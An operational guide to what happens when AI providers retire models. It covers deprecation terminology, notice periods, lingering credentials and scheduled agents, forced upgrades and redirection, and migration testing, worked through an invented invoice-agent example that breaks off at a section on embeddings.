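# Retiring an AI model safely: weights, fine-tunes, credentials, agents and integrations

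## What model retirement ends and what it leaves running

Model retirement means that the company offering an AI model withdraws it from service. From the retirement date, requests to the model fail or, at some companies, go to a newer model. Retirements are frequent. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models with retirement dates between January and November 2026, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and five other models on 11 December.

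A provider is a company that offers a model for use, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, and it has to keep computing capacity ready for every model it serves. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer.

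An operator is an organisation that builds a product, agent or workflow on a provider's model. The model stops on a date someone else chose, but the software that called it, the keys that gave access to it and the schedules that triggered it mostly have no end date and continue until someone deals with them.

### From request to answer

A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most operators never have a copy and instead send requests over the internet to the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another.

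Anthropic's *API overview* describes a typical procedure. The operator opens an account and creates an API key, a secret string that proves the operator has access. The operator's program then sends a request with the key, the API version, a model name and the text to work on. The provider checks the key, runs the model behind that name and returns the answer. Operators who reach Claude through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's, use that platform's access system.

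An API key belongs to an account and can call many models, which is partly why Anthropic's customer usage report counts requests by key and by model. When a model is retired, its name stops working, but the key still gives access to every other model the account can use.

A snapshot is a name fixed to one version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. Google moved its alias `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An operator who uses such an alias may go through several retirements without editing anything or choosing the new model.

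A model name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Claude Opus 4.5 has a dated snapshot, `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, and an undated alias, `claude-opus-4-5`. From the 4.6 generation on, the undated name is the snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns against the "common misconception" that these newer undated names point to the latest version. Using an older alias doesn't help when a model retires, because the retirement of Opus 4.5 covers both of its names.

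### What an agent adds

An agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, has parts that stay in place between requests. Anthropic's documentation for its hosted version, Claude Managed Agents, lists these parts. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, from Anthropic, describes an agent as a configuration that starts with a model and a prompt. To run the agent on a timetable, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the operator adds an environment for it to work in, an opening instruction and a schedule in cron notation, the standard shorthand for recurring times. The example in that document runs a compliance scan at 8 p.m. every Friday. The operator can also attach files, code repositories, memory stores and vaults that hold the agent's credentials for other services.

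Each time the schedule fires, it starts a new session that calls a model with nobody present. A deployment keeps the agent version it started with, so an operator who gives the agent a new model must also move the deployment to the new version. Otherwise, the schedule will keep starting the old version.

Retiring a model also leaves the agent's memory in place. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that the operator can export, manage separately from the agent and share among several agents. The successor model can read whatever the old one wrote there, including any errors.

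A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as an API key, password, token or certificate. An agent usually needs one credential to reach the model and others to reach the services it works on. One common type is an OAuth grant, a user's standing permission for an application to act on their account using tokens instead of the user's password. Another is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The companies that run those services, such as a mailbox or database, issue these credentials and have no reason to know that the model has been retired.

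An integration is any program other than an agent that calls the model or uses its output, and the operator may not have written it. Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data jobs, has a Claude connector with a default model name. *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic* sets that default to Claude Opus 4.8. In a comment beside it, a programmer advises users to set the model in their own connection settings, so that they can change it when the model is retired without waiting for a new release of the connector. An operator who relies on the default depends on a model name that isn't in their own code.

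### Withdrawn from service, not deleted

Retiring a model normally ends its standard service but does not delete its weights. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers of its chat product and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model as "formally retired". Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

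OpenAI also tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. On Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from Amazon and other companies, requests fail after a model's end of life unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's maker, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Google Cloud uses the most final wording, "permanently deactivated", but explains this as an end to access and support, which does not necessarily mean erasing the weights.

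A retirement date also applies only to the platform that set it. Anthropic's published dates cover the platforms it runs itself, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own. A model can be retired on one platform and still work on another, so an operator who uses both needs to check both dates.

### The stages and their conflicting names

Most providers take models through similar stages. A model begins as active, with full support. It becomes deprecated when the provider announces its retirement, though it still works. It is retired once it no longer answers requests through the standard service. Some providers add a legacy stage before deprecation for models that still work but have newer alternatives.

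The trouble is that providers attach these words to different stages.

| Provider | Earlier stages | Last stage before the end | No longer answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| OpenAI | Active | Deprecated | Shutdown |
| Microsoft, documentation | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| Microsoft, API value | Preview, GenerallyAvailable | Deprecating | Deprecated |
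| AWS | Active | Legacy | End-of-Life |
| Google Cloud | Stable | No separate name | Retired |
| Google, Gemini API | Preview, Generally Available | Deprecated | Shut down, or Deprecated with requests routed elsewhere |

Microsoft's use of "deprecated" is the most likely to do damage, because the word means different things in different places. In Microsoft's documentation and web portal, a deprecated model still works for existing customers. In its API, "Deprecated" means that the model has retired and every request returns the error 410 Gone, while "Deprecating" means that the model still works but is due to retire. Microsoft publishes a table for converting between the two vocabularies. Someone who has read only the documentation might write a script that raises an alarm at "Deprecated", which would be after the model had stopped working. Microsoft recommends checking the retirement date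 as well, because the status can lag behind it. In contrast to Microsoft's API, AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* uses "deprecated" to explain the value LEGACY, which applies to a model that still works.

Google uses "deprecated" in yet another way. On 6 October 2026, it applied the term to an image model with no shutdown date. Two days later, it declared Gemini 3.7 Flash deprecated and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Routing requests for an old model name to a newer model is called redirection. Microsoft gets a similar result by forced upgrade, in which it changes the model inside the operator's own deployment. On 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 this way.

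The meaning of "deprecated" changes over time and differs between a model's developer and the companies that build on it. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* used it for models closed to new customers; it now uses it for models that still work but that Anthropic no longer recommends. Deepgram, which sells voice agents built on other firms' models, wrote in *Claude Sonnet 5 Now Available* that Claude Sonnet 4 was "now deprecated", then added that Anthropic had already retired it and that any configuration naming it would produce an error. A customer who read only the first sentence would have thought there was still time to switch. The retirement date and the result of a test request are safer evidence of whether a model still works than the label.

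### Six things that end separately

In retirement, "the model" loosely refers to six different things. Different parties control them, and most do not stop when the model does.

| Thing | Who controls its end | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider, or anyone else who holds a copy | They stay in storage, and whoever has them can still run them |
| Fine-tuned models | The provider that hosts them; the operator may still hold the training examples | They stop on a date tied to the base model, which differs between hosts |
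| Model names | The provider | Requests fail, or a newer model answers them |
| Credentials | The operator, and the owner of the account or system they open | They stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Agents | The operator | The schedule keeps firing unless the platform pauses it; runs fail or proceed on another model |
| Integrations | The operator, or the vendor that wrote the software | They keep sending the old name and pass on an error or an unfamiliar model's output |

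A fine-tuned model is one trained further on an operator's own examples, and it depends on the base model it started from. Of the six, it is the most likely to stop without the operator expecting it, because its retirement date is listed under the base model's name. The date also depends on the host. At OpenAI, versions fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 mini stop with the base model on 14 January 2027. At Microsoft, deployments of versions fine-tuned from the same model have until 14 October 2027, nine months longer.

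Credentials, by contrast, can keep working after a model is retired. Anthropic customers choose an expiry for each key when they create it. The newer kind of key belongs to a particular person or service account and is designed to stop working when that identity leaves the organisation. Retiring a model doesn't remove the key's owner from the organisation, so it doesn't stop the key. Older keys that belong to a workspace still work. Mistral, a French provider, lets administrators cap the life of new keys, but the cap is off by default, and Mistral's *API key expiration policy* sets no deadline for replacing existing keys that break a new rule.

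### An invented example: the invoice agent

The small company in this example is invented, but the models and dates are real. The company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic deprecated on 23 November 2026 and will retire on 22 January 2027. The recommended replacement is Claude Opus 5.5.

The agent has two jobs. In a weekly payment run, it collects new invoices from a mailbox, checks them against the company's orders and enters the payments in the accounting system. Each quarter, on the 5th of January, April, July and October, it gathers the figures for a tax return. It reads the mailbox through an OAuth grant that an employee approved, and it writes to the accounting system through a service account.

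A second model, a classifier that the firm fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 mini at OpenAI, sorts the invoices before they reach the agent. This is an ordinary choice, since OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists classification among the recommended uses and GPT-4.1 mini among the models that accept such training. The classifier will stop working on 14 January 2027. The firm received notice of that date, but the notice was listed under GPT-4.1 mini, which nobody there thinks of as part of the invoice agent.

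If the firm does nothing, the sorting step fails from 14 January and the agent has no sorted invoices to work from, though Opus 4.5 keeps responding to requests for another eight days. After 22 January the agent's own requests fail too. Because the payment run is weekly, somebody should notice within a week or so, if only because a supplier complains. The mailbox grant, the service account and the API keys at both providers remain valid throughout. If the firm then replaces the agent with an off-the-shelf invoicing product, the unused agent's credentials still give access to the firm's mail and books.

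The tax job is harder to catch. Its January run falls on the 5th, before either model stops, and should finish normally. The next run is due on 5 April, 73 days after Opus 4.5 retires.

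## How much notice providers give and how to find everything that uses the model

The invoice company has 60 days to find every job that runs on Claude Opus 4.5, from the notice on 23 November 2026 to the retirement on 22 January 2027. That is the minimum Anthropic promises for publicly released models. OpenAI gave the company 92 days' notice for GPT-4.1 mini, which runs its classifier. This is less than the six months OpenAI publishes as its minimum for ordinary models.

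### What providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, which are finished and intended for production use, and at least three months for specialised variants and image generators. Previews, which are early versions for trial, may get as little as two weeks.

Microsoft publishes a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and makes no separate announcement later, though it emails customers at least 60 days before the date. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one available. Customers can therefore know the retirement date for over a year before they learn which model to move to.

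Google has separate rules for the two services through which it sells its models, the Gemini API for developers and a Google Cloud platform for businesses. In early 2026, Google promised Gemini API users in *Gemini models* at least two weeks' notice for preview models and two weeks' warning by email before an alias such as `gemini-flash-latest` moved to a new version. It set no minimum notice for stable models. In July, Google limited the alias warning to breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks changes to Google's documentation. Google Cloud's rule in May was to announce a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version was out, also with no minimum notice.

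| Provider | Ordinary models | Previews and variants | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | Variants and image models at least 3 months; previews as little as 2 weeks | Safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No separate rule | None |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; email at least 60 days before | Previews at least 30 days | Compliance or security |
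| Google, Gemini API | No minimum | Previews at least 2 weeks; experimental models no promise | None |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out; no minimum | No separate rule | None |

The exceptions matter because they have no minimum notice period. OpenAI can shorten its notice periods when safety or compliance concerns require it, and Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" if a model turns out to have a compliance or security problem. Microsoft also doesn't extend retirement dates. An operator whose work can't stop therefore needs a second model that it has already tested.

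Providers can also close a model to new customers before retiring it. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch and applies the rule to each subscription, its unit of billing and access, so even a company that has used the model for a year can't deploy it from a new subscription. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before retirement. An operator that reorganises its accounts during the notice period may therefore lose access to the model early.

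### What they have given

Anthropic's notices have become shorter since the first half of 2025, when it gave Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months each. All five of its notices in 2026 ran for 60 to 62 days.

OpenAI gave the full six months' notice it had promised for GPT-5. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January, which is half the promised notice. OpenAI's list of deprecations doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

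Google has broken its two-week notice rule for preview models at least once. It announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later, on 9 March. A user pointed to the rule in a forum thread, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Some other models have also had short notice. Google gave its Veo 3.0 video models 15 days in June, and in October it announced the redirection of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its changelog on the day the change took effect.

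The next table gives each model's service life, calculated from these dates. The start dates for the Claude and GPT models are taken from the model names. The end dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog.

| Model | Available from | Ended or ends | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |
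| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026, redirected | 17 months | 29 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026, redirected | 142 days | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026, redirected | 63 days | 14 days |
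| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026, redirected | 56 days | None |

Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash before its introductory price was due to end on 31 December. A model available so briefly is a particular problem for jobs that run infrequently. If the invoice company had tested its quarterly tax job on Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, the 5 October run would have used that model, but the 5 January run would use Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the company hadn't chosen.

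### Gemini 2.5 and the dates that moved

Providers can move an announced retirement date earlier or later. The Gemini 2.5 models were first due to retire on 17 June 2026, a date a developer cited in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models* when asking about replacements. By May, Google Cloud listed them as retiring "not before October 16, 2026". On 3 August, Tech Dev Notes recorded that the Gemini API documentation no longer gave any dates.

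On 18 September Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. It said that the models "are not deprecated" and that it would serve them "until further notice". According to Releasebot, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on 2 November, and began redirecting requests for them on 1 December. The smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite is still not deprecated. Google's September wording was accurate, but an operator who shelved its migration plan because of it had 29 days to restart before the redirects began. The lack of an announced shutdown date doesn't mean that a provider has promised to keep serving a model.

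Customers could also lose access by mistake before the published shutdown date. The API began returning "no longer available" errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash while its shutdown was still scheduled for October. Developers in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported production outages before service came back. Others found that new projects couldn't use 2.5 Pro, and one complained in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users* that the lifecycle documentation didn't mention the restriction.

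Providers sometimes postpone retirement dates. On 14 September, 18 days before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to retire, Google moved the date from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers who had hurried to meet the old date finished earlier than they needed to. Finishing early causes much less trouble than finishing late, so it makes sense to plan for the earliest published date.

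### One model, several dates

Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI runs it until 14 January 2027. An operator who used both companies but read only OpenAI's list would have missed Microsoft's earlier date.

Google's own platforms can also differ on when a model retires. One developer, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, found no shutdown date on the Gemini API but a date of 20 October 2026 on Google Cloud. On 16 November, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models it supported for a new service, although the Gemini API had been redirecting requests for that model since 8 October.

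Restrictions on where data can be processed can also shorten the time available to migrate. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer whose data had to stay in Canada reported that the recommended replacements ran only on global, US and EU endpoints. The customer also had two retirement dates, 20 October in an email from Google and 16 October in the documentation. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November, after both dates. If the law or a contract restricts where data can be processed, the operator should check that the replacement runs in a permitted location before planning anything else.

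### Where to look

The search should produce a list of jobs, because one model may serve many of them. The operator needs to combine several sources to get each job's model name, platform, region, key, schedule and owner, plus any fallback model.

The provider's notice may not reach the right person, so it is a poor place to start. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the platform's retirement dates rather than rely on an email. Microsoft emails the owners of subscriptions with active deployments, and if an owner has left the company, the message may go unread. A shared address helps, as do Azure Service Health alerts, which can be sent by email, text message or webhook (an automatic message to another program). These alerts are listed under "Azure OpenAI Service", so searching for the platform's current name, Microsoft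 Foundry, won't find them.

Usage records show which models the operator has called. Anthropic customers with access to the Usage page in the Claude Console can export a report by key and model, but it doesn't separate jobs that share a key. Since 30 October 2026, Google Cloud has offered a more detailed log that records the model, region and any error code for each request. Operators can tag requests with the name of a team or application. They have to turn the log on first, and it doesn't include requests made before then. It also covers only certain request methods, which don't include Google's newer Interactions API.

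The provider's list of models can supply shutdown dates. OpenAI includes a `shutdown_date` field, and Microsoft gives dates for each model and type of deployment. A short script can compare those dates with the operator's list of jobs every day and send an alert as one approaches. The script will miss any job that isn't on the operator's list. OpenAI's field is also optional, so an empty one doesn't mean that no shutdown is planned.

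A search of code and settings finds jobs that haven't run recently. It should cover source code, configuration files, environment variables, scheduler entries and workflow tools. For Opus 4.5, searching for `claude-opus-4-5` finds both the dated and undated names. On Azure, code usually contains the name the operator gave its deployment, such as `invoice-prod`, so the operator has to list the deployments and check which model each one runs. A search of the operator's own files also misses models that third-party plugins select, such as the default in the Airflow connector.

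A fallback is a model that a program calls only when its first choice fails. In a normal month it receives no requests, so it doesn't appear in usage records, but a search of settings will find it. If nobody replaces a fallback that has been retired, the company won't find out until the main model fails.

Some platforms keep a registry of agents. AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends recording each agent's purpose, owner, deployment date and dependencies, and tracking when it last ran. A registry filled in by hand misses any agents people forget to add. Google Cloud's registry can discover agents automatically across a company's projects, provided an administrator has put those projects inside the same management boundary. Comparing the owners' names with the current staff list identifies agents whose owner has left. Someone has to take over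 those agents before anyone can decide what to do with them.

An agent with an old last-run date may still be needed. AWS warns that agents for tax season, quarterly reporting and disaster recovery look idle most of the time but are essential when they run. Deleting every agent that hasn't run for a month will remove some of these.

Vendor software is the hardest to search because the operator can't see which model it calls. Vendors may also switch models before the provider retires the old one. Retell AI, which sells voice agents, moved its customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model on 2 May 2026 to avoid a shutdown then scheduled for 17 June. Google kept serving the old model until 1 December. One Retell customer had to ask about the change, in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, and was told that existing prompts might need adjusting.

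Useful questions for a vendor are:

- Which models does the product use, on which platform, and does it have a fallback?
- On what date will you move us, and can we test the new model before then?
- Who at our company will you tell, and at what address?
- If the new model does the job worse, can we stay on the old one until the provider retires it?

### Why a month of logs misses the tax return

The invoice company might log requests for 30 days after the notice, from 23 November to 23 December, and move the jobs that appear in the log. The log would include the weekly payment runs but not the tax job, which last ran on 5 October and runs next on 5 January.

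The January run wouldn't reveal the omission, because Opus 4.5 will still be working. The April run would fail, 73 days after the model's retirement, when the figures for the tax return are due and the people who handled the migration may have moved on to other work.

A usage log can miss jobs that run infrequently. If a job runs every *T* days and the log covers a shorter period of *W* days, the chance that the log includes a run is about *W*/*T*. For a quarterly job and a 30-day log, that is about one in three. Logging for an entire 60-day notice period raises the chance to two in three, but a third of quarterly jobs would still not appear until after the model is retired. A 60-day log has about a one-in-six chance of including a yearly job.

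To be sure of catching the tax job, the company needs records covering 92 days, the longest gap between its runs. Thirteen months of records would also cover yearly jobs. Even then, the company may miss the tax job in the usage export if it shares a key with the weekly payments job. The export would show both as requests from one key to one model, and the company would probably attribute them all to payments. Giving each job its own key would prevent this in future records.

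Reading the company's schedules is a more reliable way to find scheduled jobs than waiting for them to run. The cron schedule `0 6 5 1,4,7,10 *`, for example, runs a job at 6 a.m. on the 5th of January, April, July and October. Anyone who lists the schedules will see that line on the first day of the search, even if the job doesn't appear in the logs.

### A 60-day timetable

| Day | Date | Work |
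|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 November | Put one person in charge. Confirm the retirement date on every platform the company uses. |
| 1–7 | 24–30 November | Export usage as far back as the records go. Search code, settings and schedules. Write to vendors. |
| 8–14 | 1–7 December | Find an owner for each job. Decide whether to move it, replace it or shut it down. |
| 15–35 | 8–28 December | Test Claude Opus 5.5 on both of the agent's jobs, using October's figures for the tax return. Test a replacement for the classifier. |
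| 36–42 | 29 December – 4 January | Move the payments, the classifier and the tax job. |
| 43 | 5 January | Check the tax job's first real run on the new model. |
| 44–59 | 6–21 January | Export usage again and trace any remaining requests to Opus 4.5. The old classifier stops on day 52. |
| 60 | 22 January | Opus 4.5 retires. |
| 133 | 5 April | Check the first tax run after retirement. |

Much of this order depends on the tax job's January run. If the company moves the job to the new model by 4 January, the 5 January run will test that model on real figures while the old one is still available for comparison or rollback. If the job stays on Opus 4.5 for one last quarter, the January run will succeed, but it won't test whether the job will work in April.

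The second usage export has to come after 5 January for a similar reason. Once the weekly payments have moved, any further request to Opus 4.5 comes from a job the search missed or one that somebody forgot to switch. An export in late December could show no requests and still miss the tax job.

Testing takes three of the eight and a half weeks, and Christmas falls during that time. A company that closes for the holiday should start the search earlier, because Anthropic's 60-day notice period includes weekends and holidays.

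When providers give less notice, operators have to start preparing before the announcement. Users of Gemini 4 Argon have 14 days, which is enough to test and switch a few known jobs but hardly enough to find unknown ones too. Users of Gemini 3.7 Flash had no notice. For models like these, operators need an up-to-date list of jobs and a tested alternative at all times. AWS suggests reviewing the full list of agents every quarter. That is a sensible minimum, although Gemini 3.7 Flash was released and withdrawn in less than three months.

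## What happens to old requests, and how to test the replacement

On 22 January 2027, Anthropic will start returning an error to every request for Claude Opus 4.5. If the invoice company had built its agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it might have seen no error, because Google has answered requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December.

A request for a retired model can meet an error, a forced upgrade or redirection, depending on the platform and the operator's settings.

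| Retired model | Platform | Result of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude API | Error 404 |
| GPT-4o, May and August 2024 versions | Microsoft, standard deployment, automatic upgrade on | GPT-5.1 answers |
| The same versions | Microsoft, standard deployment, automatic upgrade off | Error 410 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini API | Error 404 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini API | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
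| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google Cloud | Error |

Google announced in a single notice that requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro would return errors on one platform and a newer model's answers on the other, so an operator that uses both platforms will get both results.

### Errors

Web services report the result of a request with a three-digit status code. Anthropic returns 404, "not found", for a retired model, and Google does the same for models it has shut down. Microsoft returns 410, "gone". A misspelled model name can also produce a 404, so an alert should include the requested model name so that whoever receives it can tell a typing mistake from a retirement.

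### Forced upgrade

Microsoft lets customers choose in advance what happens to a standard deployment, the pay-as-you-go kind. Microsoft's *Working with models* lists three values for the setting, `versionUpgradeOption`:

- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` upgrades the deployment within two weeks of Microsoft naming a new default version.
- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` upgrades it on the retirement date.
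- `NoAutoUpgrade` never upgrades it, so the deployment stops working on the retirement date.

If nobody has chosen a value, Microsoft upgrades the deployment at retirement. Selecting a specific model version doesn't prevent this, because Microsoft keeps that version only until it retires. An operator who prefers an error to an unfamiliar model has to set `NoAutoUpgrade`.

The setting doesn't cover what Microsoft calls provisioned deployments, where customers reserve capacity in advance. Those customers have to handle the migration themselves. Customers also have no choice with preview models, which Microsoft either upgrades or shuts down.

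The March 2026 move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 was hard to prepare for. According to a customer notice quoted in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, Microsoft would set GPT-5.1 as the replacement on 9 March, 22 days before the retirement. Before the upgrade, Microsoft didn't offer GPT-5.1 on standard deployments in any region, so customers could test it only on another deployment type, such as Global Standard, which doesn't keep processing in one region. A company with restrictions on where its data goes might have had to test with invented data.

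One customer learned of the upgrade from failed requests. In *Sudden OpenAI errors on gpt-4o*, Nijenhuis (2026) reported on 27 March that about 20% of requests had been failing since 2 a.m., although nobody at the company had changed anything. According to the error message, `max_tokens`, which caps the length of an answer, was not supported and had to be replaced with `max_completion_tokens`. A Microsoft moderator explained that the old and new models were both serving the deployment under one name during the changeover, and only the new one rejected `max_tokens`. Nijenhuis then found that Microsoft had upgraded the deployment to GPT-5.1 four days before the published retirement date.

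The company found out only because its requests included `max_tokens`, a setting the new model did not support. Without that setting, every request might have succeeded, and GPT-5.1 could have kept answering for months under the name of a GPT-4o deployment.

### Redirection

Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It charges the newer models' prices, according to Releasebot. Both replacements come from a lower tier of Google's range, though a newer Flash model can outperform an older Pro.

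A redirected request can still fail. Google warned that the newer models handle several parts of a request differently, including settings for randomness and for how much the model reasons before answering. A request that uses a removed setting can fail with error 400, "bad request". If two programs call the same old model name, one can therefore continue on the new model while the other stops.

### Whether an error is better than a substitute

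Firerun, a news site for app developers, argues in *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) that "a silent reroute is a worse deal than a shutdown." A shutdown produces errors on the first day, it explains, while a redirected request can keep succeeding with a different model at a different price.

The argument is stronger for agents. The invoice agent's mailbox grant and service account belong to the agent, so any model that answers its requests can use them. The company granted those permissions after seeing how one model handled invoices. A substitute gets the same access to the company's mail and books before anyone has seen it process an invoice.

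On the other hand, an error stops work that people may depend on. A shop whose support chatbot fails overnight might well prefer slightly different answers to none. A phone app with the old model name written into it also keeps using that name until the user installs an update, so a shutdown would break its AI feature for people the developer can't quickly reach. Google recommends its Remote Config service, which lets developers change settings in installed apps, but that helps only if the developer built it in beforehand.

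Errors are also less visible than Firerun assumes. If the company forgets its tax job, the error in April may go unread in a log until the figures are late.

Whether old requests go to a substitute model or return an error should depend on what the model can do before a person checks its work. A substitute is usually tolerable when someone reads the text before using it. For an agent that can pay, delete or send things, an error is safer, provided it alerts a named person. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) divides applications in a similar way. High-risk or regulated applications get manual upgrades, important ones upgrade when the old version expires, and low-risk ones upgrade with each new default. An agent that pays invoices belongs in the high-risk group.

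Google's redirection notices offer no equivalent of `NoAutoUpgrade`, so operators who want an error have to create it themselves. They can switch the job off before the redirection date. If the provider reports the model version in each response, the program can also compare it with the tested version and stop before taking any action if the two differ.

### Fallbacks, retries and filters

A fallback model can be shut down before it is needed. Rinkesh (2026), in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, posted logs from a program that extracts questions and answers from scanned documents. When the main model failed in June, the program tried Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both returned 404 errors because Google had shut them down 17 days earlier. A third fallback, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still worked but cut its output off at about 5,900 tokens (word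 fragments), while a typical page needed at least 10,000. According to a reply in the thread, the model's hidden reasoning had used up part of the output limit, which Rinkesh could raise in the request.

Testing each fallback weekly with a full-sized page could have caught both problems. A short test message would have found the two retired models but missed the cut-off output.

Programs often retry failed requests because many failures, such as an overloaded server, are temporary. Requests to a retired model will keep failing, so a program that retries every error until it succeeds will never stop. If it restarts the whole job each time, it also repeats the earlier steps, which may cost money or enter the same payment twice. The program should retry overloads and timeouts a limited number of times. If it receives a 400, 404 or 410 error, it should stop and alert someone.

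The most dangerous case is a safety filter that lets everything through after its model is retired. Suppose the invoice company used a small model to check each invoice for suspicious instructions, and the program held back an invoice only if the model answered "UNSAFE". Once that model is retired, each check returns an error instead of "UNSAFE", so the program sends every invoice to the agent. Engineers call this failing open. A filter redirected to a new model can fail the same way if the new model answers in a full sentence and the program recognizes only the single word.

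The fix is to reverse the condition so that an invoice goes through only if the filter returns exactly "SAFE". Any other result, including an error, holds the invoice for a person to review. The company can test this in a few minutes by giving a copy of the filter a model name that doesn't exist and checking that invoices are held.

### Settings that the new model rejects

The invoice company could run into this kind of problem in its migration. Programmers often set `temperature`, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero for more repeatable results. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts this under the older versions of Anthropic's API. Claude models from 4.7 onwards, including the replacement, Opus 5.5, return error 400 if a request sets `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k` to anything but the default. In the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed all three settings for every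 model.

The API version sets the format of requests and answers, while the model version determines what the model does with them. Nagvekar advises changing them separately and calls changing both at once the riskiest kind of migration. The invoice company should first remove `temperature` while still using Opus 4.5, then change the model, and update the API version later, so that if something goes wrong, it will know which change caused it.

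Searching the operator's code may not be enough to find an old setting. In *Showing error 400 unsupported parameter max token*, Kwok (2026) describes renaming the setting in a web app's configuration after moving to GPT-5.1 and still getting the same error. The moderator in Nijenhuis's thread noted that some older client libraries add `max_tokens` to requests automatically. The reliable check is to inspect the request the program sends.

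Some programs also write the start of the model's answer for it, a technique called prefilling. An opening brace, for example, makes the model more likely to continue in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model doesn't support prefilled turns, so operators have to remove them and find another way to get the format they need.

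A changed default produces no error. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that the new model's default reasoning level is high, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash's was medium. Requests that don't set the level may become slower and more expensive, and a program with a short time limit may time out before the answer arrives.

### Tools that change their names

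On 17 September 2026, Google replaced the May version of Antigravity, an agent it hosts for developers, and gave customers 18 days before shutting down the old version. The new version uses different tools for working with files.

| Task | May version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | `write_file` | `write_to_file` |
| Edit a file | `write_file`, rewriting the whole file | `replace_file_content`, replacing a range of lines |
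| Read a file | `read_file`, by byte position | `view_file`, by line number |
| List a directory | `list_files` | `list_dir` |
| Search files | No tool; the agent used shell commands | `find_by_name` and `grep_search` |

Customers who ran the agent on Google's computers and used just its final output had to change only the version name. Those who ran the tools on their own machines, or whose software read the agent's tool calls, had to rewrite the code that did this.

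The changed names can also weaken security controls. Suppose a company's program asks a person to approve every call to `write_file`. A programmer adds support for the new tools to get the agent running again, but forgets to update the approval rule. The agent can then create files with `write_to_file` without approval. A rule that permits only listed tools would have stopped the agent until someone reviewed the new names.

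### Embeddings that no longer match

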